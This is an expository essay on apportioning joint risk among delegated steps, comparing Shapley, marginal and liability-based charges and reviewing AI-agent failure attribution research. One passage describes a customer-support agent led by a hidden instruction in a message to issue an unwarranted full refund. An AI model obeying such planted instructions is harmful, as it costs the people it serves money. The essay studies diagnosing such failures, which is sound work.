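Suppose steps A, B and C have benefits of 7, 4 and 5 points, and that these benefits add up. A benefit of 7 means that the board would accept up to 7 points of risk to get it. The board calculates each step's charge from the full set of three steps, and takes the step if its benefit exceeds its charge. The last two rows show two ways of deciding without charges.

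| Rule | Charges for A, B and C | Steps taken | Benefit minus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-in contributions | 2, 1, 0 | A, B and C | 16 − 18 = −2 |
| Last-in contributions | 17, 13, 9 | None | 0 |
| Shapley shares | 8.5, 6, 3.5 | C | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Equal shares | 6, 6, 6 | A | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Risk added to the steps already in place, in the order A, B, C | 2, 7, 3 | A and C | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Comparison of all eight sets | None | B and C | 9 − 1 = 8 |

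If the board uses first-in charges, which leave out the interactions, it accepts a plan that is worse than doing nothing. It rejects everything if it uses last-in charges, which count the interactions repeatedly. Shapley and equal shares avoid both errors, but with either one the board accepts only a single step when two would be better.

The Shapley rule leads the board to refuse B when it should accept it. The rule assigns B 6 points of risk against a benefit of 4, but 5 of the 6 points come from interactions that require A. Because the board also refuses A, those interactions could not occur, and B would have added only 1 point of risk.

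Deciding one step at a time avoids this mistake, because the board measures each addition from the steps it has already accepted. When the board reaches C, it has taken A and refused B, so C adds 3 points rather than 9. But the result depends on the order. If the board considers A before B, it ends up with A and C, wherever C comes in the order. If it considers B before A, it gets the better pair, B and C. The plan of A and C is one of Parfit's low peaks, because no single change improves it. To reach the better pair, the board would have to drop A and add B together.

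A board can avoid this problem by looking ahead. If it considers A first, it can work out that accepting A leads to a final result of 7 and refusing A leads to 8. It should therefore refuse A, even though A's benefit exceeds its immediate risk by 5 points. This fuller marginal comparison includes what a step leads to, and here it gives the same plan as comparing all eight sets.

A defender of Shapley shares could object that the board should recalculate the charges whenever it drops a step. B falls 2 points short of its charge, the largest shortfall, so the board would drop it first. The charges for A and C alone are then 3.5 and 1.5, and both steps pass, for a result of 7. Shapley charges add up to the total risk, so if every step's benefit covers its charge within the chosen set, the plan's total benefit covers its total risk. First-in charges don't guarantee this. But a plan can pass the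 Shapley test without being the best one available.

Shares can also lead to better decisions than a short-sighted marginal rule. Suppose either of two steps is enough to create the whole 10 points of risk, and each has a benefit of 6 points. A board that considers the steps one at a time refuses both, because each would add 10 points of risk for 6 of benefit. If it instead compares each step's benefit with its Shapley share of 5, it takes both and gains 12 − 10 = 2 points. But if the benefits are 6 and 3, the same shares lead it to take only the first step. That step's share was 5 because the risk was split between two steps. Taken alone, it creates all 10 points of risk, and the board loses 4 points.

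### The dispute over what to fund

Effective altruists have argued about the same problem in choosing what to fund. Sempere's case of two donors, Alice and Bob, seemed to show that donors should seek the largest Shapley share. An early critic supposed instead that Alice had already paid her $1,000 towards the joint project. Bob can either complete that project, which produces 15 units of good, or fund a separate one worth 10. His share of the joint project is still 7.5, so if he simply compares shares, he will choose the separate project and produce 5 fewer units of good.

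The critic suggested treating Alice's payment as fixed and counting only people whose decisions are still open as contributors. Bob is then the only contributor, so his Shapley share equals his marginal contribution. This repair works because it produces the figure that critics of shares already wanted to use. Manheim's doubt about treating commitments as fixed applies here too, because other funders watch what a large funder does and adjust later.

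The discussion under *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* includes a case where all the decisions are open. Three teams could each try to develop something worth 8 units. Each attempt costs 2 units and has an independent 50 percent chance of success.

| Teams that try | Expected value | Cost | Net value | Net value added by the last team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
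| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | −1 |

One or two teams would be best. The commenter who proposed the case miscalculated the shares, and another commenter, Vasco Grilo, corrected them. With three possible teams, each has a Shapley share of one third of the net value of 1. If every team with a positive share goes ahead, all three will, and the result will be worse than with two.

Grilo replied that a positive share means only that trying is better than doing nothing, and that teams should compare it with their other options. That comparison can also mislead. Each team's share of the expected value is 7/3 for a cost of 2, or about 1.17 units of value per unit of cost, but the third team adds only 1 unit for the same cost, or 0.5 per unit of cost. If it could produce 1 unit of value per unit of cost elsewhere, it should move, but comparing that option with its share would lead it to stay.

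A share can even have the wrong sign. Manheim's post includes an example in which a bystander pushes paramedics aside to perform CPR and injures the patient's spine. A commenter suspected that the bystander's Shapley share might still be positive. It can be. If a rescue by the paramedics is worth 10, and a rescue by the bystander, with the injury, is worth 6 whether or not the paramedics are there, then the bystander adds 6 when counted first and −4 when counted second. The Shapley share is the average, +1, although pushing in makes the result 4 points worse.

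The same commenter objected more generally that donors who each maximise their own share may do redundant work because it earns them credit. If they instead maximise the sum of everyone's shares, they don't need to calculate the shares, because the sum is by definition the total. Manheim conceded that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" for this, but complained that advising funders to predict other people's behaviour better amounts to telling them to get the right answer. The complaint is fair where several parties choose separately, but a board that controls all the steps doesn't have to predict anyone else's behaviour.

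*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* adds a case in which a donor pays $100 to have life-saving medicine delivered. If a person delivers it, an equal division gives the donor half the credit. If a robot delivers it, the donor gets all the credit, although the cost and the result are the same. A reader replied that dividing credit and choosing an action are separate tasks, and a defender of equal shares could say the same to Parfit. This seems right, but it means that shares give a decision-maker little guidance on which action to choose.

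### Shares as a guide to inspection and repair

Shares are easier to defend as a way to decide where to look. Suppose an organisation has taken P and Q, the two overlapping grants of authority over payments, and has also let an AI system write the canteen menu. All three last-in contributions are zero, so an auditor who tests reversing one step at a time will find no change in the risk. The Shapley shares are 5, 5 and 0, so an auditor who uses them will look at the two payment grants and can then discover that revoking both removes the whole risk.

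A decision-maker can rely on a share most safely when no step lowers the risk. Each of a step's marginal contributions is then zero or positive, and all of them count towards its average, so a share of zero proves that the step adds no risk in any combination.

A zero share proves much less when contributions can be negative. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, study models with yes-or-no inputs. They call an input irrelevant if it appears in none of the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the model's answer. In one four-input example, the third input is irrelevant but has a share of about 0.083, while the fourth is relevant but has a share of zero. The fourth input raises the average output in some combinations and lowers it by the same amounts in others. An inspector guided by the shares would examine the wrong input. Huang and Marques-Silva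 prove such models exist for any number of inputs above a small minimum. Their method averages over possible values of the missing inputs, whereas a missing delegation step is absent altogether. Contributions can still cancel out in the same way if a step is dangerous in some combinations and protective in others.

A decision-maker can also use shares to rank steps for repair. Wang and colleagues found a class of functions for which choosing items by Shapley share is optimal, however many items one wants to keep. In these functions, each item has a fixed weight, and the value of a set depends only on its total weight and never falls as that total rises. The running example has this form if A has a weight of 4, B a weight of 2 and C a weight of 1. As the total weight rises from 0 to 7 in steps of 1, the risk is 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 9 and 18.

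To keep the risk as low as possible, the board should therefore keep the steps with the smallest shares. It should keep B and C if it can keep two, and C if it can keep only one. Both answers are correct. The ranking works here even though the same shares gave poor results as charges, because a ranking depends only on the order of the shares, while a comparison with benefits depends on their size.

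Experiments with training data support this limited use. Wang and colleagues used Shapley shares to choose training sets from several datasets, with varying numbers of items deliberately mislabelled. When no items were mislabelled, the chosen sets were often about as good as random ones, and clearly worse than the best of 50,000 random sets. When many items were mislabelled, the chosen sets matched or beat the best random set. Shares are good at separating bad items from good ones, but poor at finding good combinations of sound items.

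The researchers also found a way to predict when the ranking will work. They fitted a function of the weighted form to a sample of sets whose values they knew. The closer the fit, the better the shares usually performed. A poor fit was less conclusive because the results varied widely.

When there are too many combinations to compare them all, a board could use the shares to choose which ones to compare. With twenty steps, it could estimate the shares from a sample of orderings of the steps, pick the five steps with the largest shares, and compare all 32 ways of keeping or cancelling those five while leaving the other fifteen in place. It might miss a dangerous combination of steps with modest shares, but it would at least choose between plans by their actual risks.

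Tian and colleagues suggest splitting a complicated total into simpler parts as another way to make shares more useful. They calculate each training item's share of the model's success on each test case separately, where an item usually either helps or hurts. They then combine these shares with diminishing returns, so an item adds little on test cases where the chosen set already does well. In their experiments, this made Shapley-based selection considerably more reliable. A board could likewise calculate separate shares for separate harms, such as lost payments and lost control of operations, to avoid spending its whole repair budget on two causes of the same harm.

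The board should recalculate the shares after each repair, whichever list it uses. In the running example, A has the largest share, and cancelling A lowers the risk from 18 points to 1. B is next on the original list, with a share of 6, but cancelling B after A would remove only the 1 point that remains.

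## Whether shares that sum to the total can reward caution

A board that decides on every step can compare whole plans and ignore shares. When departments decide on their own steps, the organisation can charge each department for its share of the risk, but the charge may be too small to make anyone careful.

### Two departments and one precaution

Suppose a harm of 10 points occurs only if two departments are both careless. Either can prevent it by giving up 6 points to take care, so the total loss is smallest when exactly one of them does.

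Under Shapley charges, two careless departments owe 5 points each. A department that expects the other to be careless would have to spend 6 points on caution to avoid a charge of 5. If it expects the other to be careful, it would owe nothing anyway. Both therefore stay careless, and the organisation loses 10 points.

Suppose instead that each department owes its last-in contribution, which is the harm it could have prevented by taking care itself.

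| Departments that take care | Harm | Cost of care | Total loss | Shapley charge per careless department | Last-in charge per careless department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| One | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 12 | 12 | – | – |

A department that expects the other to be careless will now take care, losing 6 points to avoid a charge of 10. One of them takes care, the total loss falls to 6, and neither is charged. But the threatened charges sum to 20, twice the harm. The departments must also settle which one will take care. If they can't, each might do so with a probability of 0.4, where its average loss is 6 whether it takes care or not. Both are then careless 36 percent of the time, and the expected total loss is 0.8 × 6 + 0.36 × 10 = 8.4 points.

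Legal scholars call the weakness of shared charges "dilution of liability". Dillbary (2013), in *Tortfest*, illustrates it with four bystanders who could each prevent a $100 injury by spending $60. If they share the liability equally, each expects to pay $25, so nobody acts. With fifty bystanders, nobody would spend more than $2. The usual remedy in this literature is to hold one conspicuous party liable for everything, ideally the one who can prevent the harm most cheaply. Even an arbitrary choice such as the tallest bystander can work, if everyone can see who that is. The drawback is that others equally at fault pay nothing.

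Under this remedy, the shares still sum to the total. In the example of the two departments, charging one 7 points and the other 3 would be enough, because 7 exceeds the cost of care. The Shapley rule can't do this because it gives interchangeable departments equal shares.

Dilution can also be useful. In Dillbary's other example, campers' fires could merge and destroy a $90 cabin, and care costs each camper $40. With two campers, care is worthwhile at $80 in total, and each will spend $40 to avoid a $45 share of the liability. With three, care would cost $120, more than the cabin is worth, and none will spend $40 to avoid a $30 share. Sharing the liability therefore discourages care when it is not worthwhile, but only if each camper expects the others to be careless, because a camper who was the only careless one would owe the full $90.

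In the three-step organisation, a department can shift much of the risk it creates onto others. If A and B are in place, letting the reserve staff go (C) adds 9 points, but the staffing department's Shapley charge is only 3.5. The other 5.5 points fall on the other two departments, with A's charge rising from 5 to 8.5 and B's from 4 to 6. If the dismissals save the equivalent of 5 points, they look worthwhile to the staffing department but leave the organisation 4 points worse off.

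### Holmstrom's theorem on teams

Charging one conspicuous department works when one precaution is enough. It can fail when the best outcome needs some care from everyone. The economist Bengt Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem for teams of workers, in a paper that appeared in a journal in 1982. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in the original proof, gives the central theorem with these assumptions:

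- Two or more members each choose how much effort to make. Nobody else can observe this, so pay can depend only on the team's total output.
- Output rises smoothly with each member's effort, without increasing returns. The cost of effort also rises smoothly, and each extra unit costs at least as much as the last.
- Members care only about their pay minus the cost of their own effort.
- The best combination of efforts needs some effort from everyone and produces more than it costs.

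An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if nobody would gain by changing only their own decision. The theorem is that if pay always sums exactly to output, no sharing rule makes the best combination of efforts stable.

The proof considers a small fall in output, ε. At the best combination, a little more effort from any member costs exactly as much as it produces. A member who cuts back enough to lower output by ε therefore saves about ε. To deter this, that member's pay must fall by at least about ε. But nobody can tell who cut back, so the pay of all n members must fall by that much, or about nε in total. Since pay sums to output, total pay can fall only by ε. In symbols, if kⱼ(ε) is what member j would save by cutting back,

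ε ≥ k₁(ε) + k₂(ε) + … + kₙ(ε).

Dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero turns each term on the right into 1. This leaves 1 ≥ n, which is impossible for a team of two or more. The argument doesn't require the sharing rule to be smooth, so it also covers bonuses for reaching a target.

In delegation, output is the risk that departments remove, and effort is the care they take. Suppose each of two departments can remove *a* points of risk at a cost of *a*²/20. The net gain is largest when each removes 10 points, for a total benefit of 20 and a total cost of 10. If each department bears half of the remaining risk, it removes only 5 points, because removing another would cost it more than the half point it would save. The net gain then falls from 10 to 7.5.

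The organisation can avoid the theorem's result if it stops dividing the whole total among the departments. Border's solution is to pay each member a bonus slightly above the cost of the best effort, but only if the team reaches the best output. Here, each department could get 6 points if together they remove 20. If either falls short, neither gets anything, and somebody outside the team keeps the benefit. Holmstrom concludes that running such schemes is a reason to have a separate owner, and that firms with one have an advantage over partnerships. But both departments may also do nothing, and this bad outcome is stable because either one acting alone would have to spend 20 points to earn its bonus of 6.

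Holmstrom's theorem applies only when nobody can observe individual effort. A board may see which department deviated from an agreed plan and charge it for the whole loss, in which case the charges still sum to the total. Shapley shares also use information about who took which step, so the theorem doesn't rule them out as incentives. They fail in the two-department example because they charge each department for half of a harm that either could have prevented.

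### Making everyone liable for the whole excess

*Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (Cooter and Porat, 2007) proposes a legal rule for cases where the authorities can measure the total harm but not each party's contribution. Each party owes the full amount by which the total exceeds a target, set at the harm that would remain if everyone behaved efficiently.

In an example from Cooter and Porat's 2005 working paper, five factories discharge 600 units of pollution into a river, and the target is 500. If they carry on, each owes damages for the full excess of 100 units, so together they pay for 500. A factory that cuts its discharge by one unit saves the charge for that unit, which equals the whole benefit to the public. The factories therefore cut pollution to the target and owe no damages.

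The rule also affects how much the factories produce. In another example, a factory can remove 30 units of harm with precautions that cost 15, and another 20 units by cutting production at a cost of 10. Both are worthwhile, but a negligence rule gives the factory a reason only to take the precautions, because the court judges only how carefully it operated. Liability for excess harm makes it take the precautions and cut production. By analogy, penalties for careless delegation would not discourage a department from delegating too much, as long as it delegated carefully.

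Cooter and Porat set three conditions for the rule: the authorities must be able to prove the total harm, they must be able to calculate the best total, and there must not be too many parties. They consider the rule impractical for car accidents, for example, because there are too many drivers. If the target is too strict, or bad luck causes a harm that good care could not prevent, the parties pay several times over. Under an earlier proposal for pollution taxes, each polluter would also receive a subsidy when the group did better than the target. Cooter and Porat reject the subsidy because polluters could profit by reducing pollution more than is worthwhile.

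Their proofs also assume that harm varies with behaviour in a regular way, and the rule can fail when whole steps interact. Suppose again that A, B and C have benefits of 7, 4 and 5 points. The best plan is B and C, so the target is 1 point of risk. If the organisation has taken A and C instead, the risk is 5 and every department is charged 4. Cancelling A would reduce its department's charge by 4 points but lose it a benefit of 7. Cancelling C would reduce its department's charge by 3 but lose it a benefit of 5. Adding B would bring its department a benefit of 4 but raise every department's charge by 13. No department gains by changing its own decision, so the organisation never reaches the better plan.

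### Blame in teams of software agents

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compare rules for blaming agents that act together over time. They measure how far a team's expected result falls short of the best possible. For every group of agents S, they calculate Δ(S), the part of the shortfall that the group could have recovered by acting as well as possible while everyone else acted as before. In the three-step example, Δ(S) is the risk removed by cancelling the steps in S.

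Marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have recovered alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare this with the Shapley and Banzhaf rules and with a rule of their own called average participation. It takes each possible group, divides what the group could have recovered equally among the members who matter, and averages the results over all groups. An agent matters if it changes what at least one group can recover. For such an agent,

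βᵢ = [1 ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)] × Σ Δ(S) ÷ k(S),

where the sum runs over all groups that include agent i, and k(S) is the number of members of S who matter. Agents who never matter get no blame. For step A this gives (17 + 18/2 + 17/2 + 18/3) ÷ 7, or about 5.8.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 17 | 13 | 9 | 39 |
| Shapley | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 18 |
| Banzhaf | 8 | 5.5 | 3 | 16.5 |
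| Average participation | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 15.4 |

Another rule, called max-efficient rationality, assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have recovered. In the running example, it can assign all 18 points, but it allows many ways of dividing them. When no agent could have recovered anything alone, it assigns no blame.

A rule meant to encourage good performance should not increase an agent's blame when a change in that agent's behaviour improves the team's performance. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can always meet this condition while also dividing the blame in full, satisfying symmetry and assigning zero blame to agents who never matter.

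The proof uses two agents who each choose action 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0. Every other combination earns 0.9.

- Suppose both choose 0. The team falls short by 2, and either agent could have recovered all of it alone. By symmetry and full division, each gets a blame of 1.
- Suppose the first agent switches to action 1. The team now earns 0.9 and falls short by 1.1. The second agent no longer matters, because the team earns 0.9 whatever it does, so the first agent gets all the blame.

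The first agent improved the result, but its blame rose from 1 to 1.1. Before the switch, it shared the blame with an agent who could also have repaired the damage, and the switch made that agent powerless.

Dropping the symmetry condition and treating the agents unequally doesn't solve the problem. If the second agent had switched to action 1 instead, its blame would have been 1.1. To avoid punishing either switch, a rule would have to assign each agent at least 1.1 when both choose 0. Those shares would total at least 2.2, which is more than the shortfall of 2. Weighted Shapley shares therefore have the same problem.

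Average participation avoids the problem here by leaving some of the shortfall unassigned. The first agent's blame falls from 1 to about 0.73 when it switches. In general, the rule guarantees that better performance won't bring more blame only if the same agents matter before and after the change. It also doesn't guarantee that blame falls by enough to make care worthwhile. In the two-department example, it assigns each department (10 + 10/2) ÷ 3 = 5 points, the same as the Shapley rule, so both stay careless.

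The experiments include a supervisor of the kind AI delegation often requires. On a grid of 64 squares, one agent steers towards a goal, and the supervisor can override its moves for a small penalty. The supervisor plans its interventions using an estimate of how often the first agent acts well. It performs best when this estimate is correct, so a rule that rewards performance should blame it least then. Marginal contribution and average participation blamed it least when the estimate was correct, but the Shapley and Banzhaf rules did not. A supervisor trying to minimise its Shapley blame would therefore have a reason to intervene less well than it could.

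The second experiment tested the rules when agents must coordinate. Four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower level. The team gains a point in each round if the agents on the lower level have enough combined weight, and loses one otherwise. All four always choose the upper level. With required weights of 1, 7, 9 and 10, at least one, two, three and four agents respectively must switch to the lower level for the team to gain the point. The table shows the total blame as a percentage of the shortfall, calculated from these weights.

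| Fewest agents who must change | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 125% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

Marginal contribution assigns the team too much total blame when any agent could have repaired the damage alone, and assigns no blame when the repair needs two agents. Average participation never assigns too much total blame, but the amount shrinks as more agents have to change together, until it would hardly deter anyone.

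Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested cases where the person assigning blame doesn't know exactly how the agents behave. Calculating Shapley blame from a best estimate typically over-blamed an agent, and more so as uncertainty grew. They therefore adapted each rule so that an agent gets no more blame than it would if its behaviour were fully known. They call this property Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Of the adapted rules, average participation stayed closest to its full-information result. The adapted Shapley rule assigned more blame than average participation but moved further from its full-information result.

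They see a tendency for rules that assign more blame to be less robust to uncertainty. The exceptions were marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality, which were the least robust of all and assigned no blame even under slight uncertainty. Assigning too little blame is also a problem, since agents who expect lower penalties have less reason to behave well.

### What Shapley charges do achieve

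Shapley charges ensure that departments responding to each other's decisions eventually settle on a plan, which might not happen otherwise. This follows from a figure calculated by dividing each source of risk by the number of steps it needs and adding the results. For all three steps, the figure is 2 + 1 + 6/2 + 3/2 + 6/3 = 9.5. Without A it is 1, and the difference of 8.5 is A's Shapley charge. Removing any step from any plan likewise lowers the figure by that step's charge. So whenever a department gains by changing its decision, the total benefits minus this figure also rise. Because the number of plans is finite, the changes must eventually stop.

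With last-in charges, the departments respond to the joint risk itself. A department gains only if the organisation does, so the best plan is always stable. With Shapley charges, they respond to a figure that includes only a fraction of each interaction. For the two careless departments, it includes only 5 of the harm of 10, which is less than the 6 that a precaution costs.

*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) studies a broad class of games in which people choose what to use and share the resulting costs or revenues. Only Shapley shares and their weighted versions both sum to the total and guarantee a stable outcome in every such game. Equal shares, for example, can leave people without a stable outcome unless the cost depends only on how many people share it. Marginal charges guarantee that the best outcome is stable,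 but they need not sum to the total.

A stable outcome can still be a poor one. In *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games*, Augustine, Chen and colleagues (2010) consider workers who choose among companies, where a worker adds less profit to a larger team than to a smaller one. The last column below gives an upper bound on the ratio of the best total profit to the total profit in a stable outcome.

| How a company divides its profit | Sums to the total | Best outcome always stable | Limit on the loss, for n workers |
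|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions | No | Yes | 2 |
| Shapley shares | Yes | No | 2 − 1/n |
| Increments in order of joining | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Under Shapley shares, even the best stable outcome can fall short of the best possible total. Augustine and colleagues construct cases with n workers where the best possible total is 2 − 4/(n + 1) times as large, which is 1.6 times for nine workers.

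Dividing profit by order of joining does well in this comparison because a worker who moves joins last and gets exactly what they add. Historical increments work similarly for delegation, since the staffing department would owe all 9 points that C adds. But they give the earlier departments little reason to repair anything. Cancelling A would remove 17 points of risk, but A's department would save only the 2 points it was charged at the start.

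Marginal charges can have bad stable outcomes too, especially when steps duplicate each other. Take P and Q, the two overlapping grants of authority over payments, and suppose that each department loses 3 points if it gives up its grant. Giving up both is best, because the departments lose 6 points in total and remove 10 points of risk. But while both grants are in force, each has a last-in charge of zero, so neither department gives up its grant. Shapley charges, which sum to the total, do reward caution here. Each department owes 5 and would rather lose 3. A department left with the only grant would owe 10, so it would give that up as well.

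Shapley charges can also have a better worst case than marginal charges when each added user raises the others' costs. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games*, calculated the worst stable outcome for 20 participants under several rules. When costs grew with the square of the number of users, the worst-case ratio of actual to lowest possible cost was 1.24 times as high under Shapley charges as under the best rule they could design, and 1.49 times as high under marginal charges. When costs grew with the number of users raised to the power 1.2, the best rule charged two users 48.4 percent of the cost each, which adds up to slightly less than the full cost. Marginal charges were 56.4 percent each.

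Stability is not guaranteed in a closely related problem. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a platform that divides a fixed budget among contributors, who each have a private cost and decide whether to take part. If the platform pays them in proportion to their Shapley shares, there may be no stable outcome, because someone would always gain by joining or leaving. This can happen even with only four contributors whose costs are small compared with the budget. Earlier guarantees don't apply because the payments sum to a fixed budget, not to the value the contributors create.

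If each contributor is paid the budget multiplied by their marginal contribution and divided by the total value, a stable outcome always exists, provided that every contributor's cost is below the budget and contributions have diminishing returns. The best affordable value is then at most (2 − λ)/(1 − λ) times the value in a stable outcome, where λ is the largest individual cost as a fraction of the budget. For λ = 0.1, this factor is about 2.1. No fixed payment rule that ignores private costs can guarantee a factor below 2. Shapley payments may not produce a stable outcome, but a similar limit applies to the average result if contributors keep adjusting their decisions with standard learning methods. If an insurer returned a fixed pool of premiums to careful departments in proportion to their Shapley shares, departments could likewise keep changing their minds about whether to take part.

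## Whether joint risk can be measured well enough to divide

The shares and charges in the three-step example come from an invented table of risks. A real organisation would have to estimate v(S) for every combination of steps, including ones it has never tried.

Measurement is most realistic for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as searching the web, editing code or making payments. Software can record what an agent does, return to any point in the run, change an action and let the agent continue. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups used such records to work out which step had made a run fail, and some used Shapley shares to divide the failure among the steps.

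### Replaying a failed run

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but the agent had made that decision one step earlier. Shah's method looks for the decisive step as follows:

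1. Return to one step, keep everything before it as recorded, and let the same agent choose its action again. A language model's choices are partly random, so the new action may differ.
2. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
3. Compare how often the new runs end badly with the outcome of the recorded run. The difference is the step's effect.
4. Repeat for every step, and pick the last one whose effect is clearly different from zero.

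The method picks the last step with a clear effect, since that is the last point at which choosing again could still have saved the run. Shah calls it the point of commitment. The method doesn't pick the step with the largest effect, because redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. Even an irrelevant first step then seems to matter, since redrawing it gives the agent another chance at the decisive one.

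Attributing the risk to a single step works poorly when several steps interact, so the program also estimates Shapley shares. The value v(S) is the chance of a bad outcome when the steps in S stay as recorded and the agent chooses all the others again. The program samples random orders of the steps and pairs each order with its reverse. It reruns the agent even when a combination of steps has come up before, because reusing results would make the averages look more certain than they are.

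### Two steps that fail together

To check the shares, Shah used a small artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. A third step has no influence. The true total is 1 − q² = 0.91, where q is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, so q must be 0.3.

| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One of the two | 0.3 |
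| Both | 1 |

Each step's first-in contribution is 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and its last-in contribution is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The last-in contributions sum to 1.4, more than the total of 0.91, because each includes the whole interaction. Each step's true Shapley share is the average of 0.21 and 0.7, which is 0.455. The program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and close to zero for the irrelevant step. Its shares summed to 0.909.

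These last-in figures hold the other step fixed. The four-stage method also redraws the later step when it redraws the earlier one, so it overcounts even more. It gives the earlier step an effect of 0.91 and the later one 0.7, which sum to 1.61.

The point of commitment here is the later step, so the earlier one gets no blame. If either mistake had been enough on its own to ruin the run, the point of commitment would be the earlier step, because nothing the agent did afterwards could have saved the run. Historical increments have the same bias.

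The test shows that the sampling works when the answer is known. Shah's accuracy tests use only small artificial models, and the agent demonstrations use simulated tools because nobody can undo a real refund to try again. Hosted language models may also respond differently to identical requests, so a replay isn't always exact.

Redrawing a step also measures only the risk that varies between draws. If the agent made the same mistake every time, q would be 1 and the total would be 1 − 1 = 0, so no step would get a share of a certain failure. An organisation deciding whether to delegate needs to compare the agent with a person or a different system. Shah's program can force a different action or switch to another model, but somebody has to choose the alternative.

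### Faults planted in a payment system

In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) made replay exact by testing simple rule-following programs instead of language models. The programs handle uncertain payments in a simulated system where messages can arrive late, twice or not at all. Sharma planted known causes of loss in 545 episodes, along with harmless faults as distractions, and checked which methods could find the causes.

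| Planted cause | Episodes | Found by repairing one message at a time | Found with Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message fault | 169 | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, harmful only together | 126 | 100% | 100% |
| Two faults, either one enough | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| The program's own decision | 180 | 100% | 100% |

Repairing one fault can have zero effect when another fault is enough to cause the same loss, which is the familiar problem of duplicate causes. Interactions between faults were common. In 27.8 percent of the 320 episodes in which message faults cost money, the effects of repairing each fault alone did not add up to the total. In 5.6 percent, repairing any one fault alone had no effect.

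Repairing the causes that the one-at-a-time method identified removed 82.4 percent of the loss, and repairing those with the largest Shapley shares removed all of it. A third method, which searches for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair would prevent the loss, also removed all of it. That search needed 2.3 replays per episode on average, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley shares. Sharma concludes that the shares are worth the extra replays only when somebody needs the full division, because the search is enough for deciding what to repair.

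Sharma also tested a method that could change only the program's actions, not the messages. It attributed $114,383.40 of losses from message faults to the program, and acting on its findings recovered none of the money those faults had cost. Shares that sum to the total have the same weakness, because the risk from a missing cause goes to the listed causes. Suppose an analyst lists only A and B, leaving out C because no AI system acts when the organisation lets its reserve staff go. With C always in place, A adds 5 points when counted first and 17 when counted last, and B adds 1 and 13. Their shares become 11 and 7, which still sum to 18, so the analyst cannot tell from the figures that C is missing.

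### Benchmarks that look for one decisive step

In most tests on language-model agents, the task has been to find the single step that made a run fail. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents, and human annotators have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. An algorithm generated some of the teams, which took 5 to 10 steps, and people designed others, which took up to 130.

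In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) combine Shapley shares with causal discovery, which infers from records which steps influenced which others. They use the shares to measure each agent's importance and then estimate how much the result would have improved if a suspected agent or step had worked properly. The table shows how often each method found the marked step.

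| Method | Algorithm-generated teams | Hand-designed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| A language model reads the whole record | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| A language model reads one step at a time | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | 36.2% | 18.2% |

Without the Shapley shares, the combined method's accuracy at finding the step fell from 36.2 to 24.5 percent on the algorithm-generated teams. Even with the shares, it missed the step in most cases. It also named the responsible agent in those teams correctly only 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for a language model reading the whole record.

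Ma and colleagues then tested whether a diagnosis could prevent the failure. In 50 failed runs, they had a language model rewrite the faulty instruction, for example by adding the year to a search for Oscar-winning films. The runs then resumed from the repaired step and succeeded in 37.8 percent of cases, compared with 15.4 percent without a correction and 18.3 percent after a random change. This is good evidence that the diagnoses were useful, but weaker evidence about the shares, because each diagnosis also explained what had gone wrong and the researchers did not run the repair test without Shapley values.

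Incomplete records are part of the difficulty. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures, because the records contain what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete records and working copies of the systems for replay. An AI investigator found the decisive step in about 17 percent of cases from the agents' outputs alone, 30.3 percent from the full record, and 33.3 percent when it could also replay the run.

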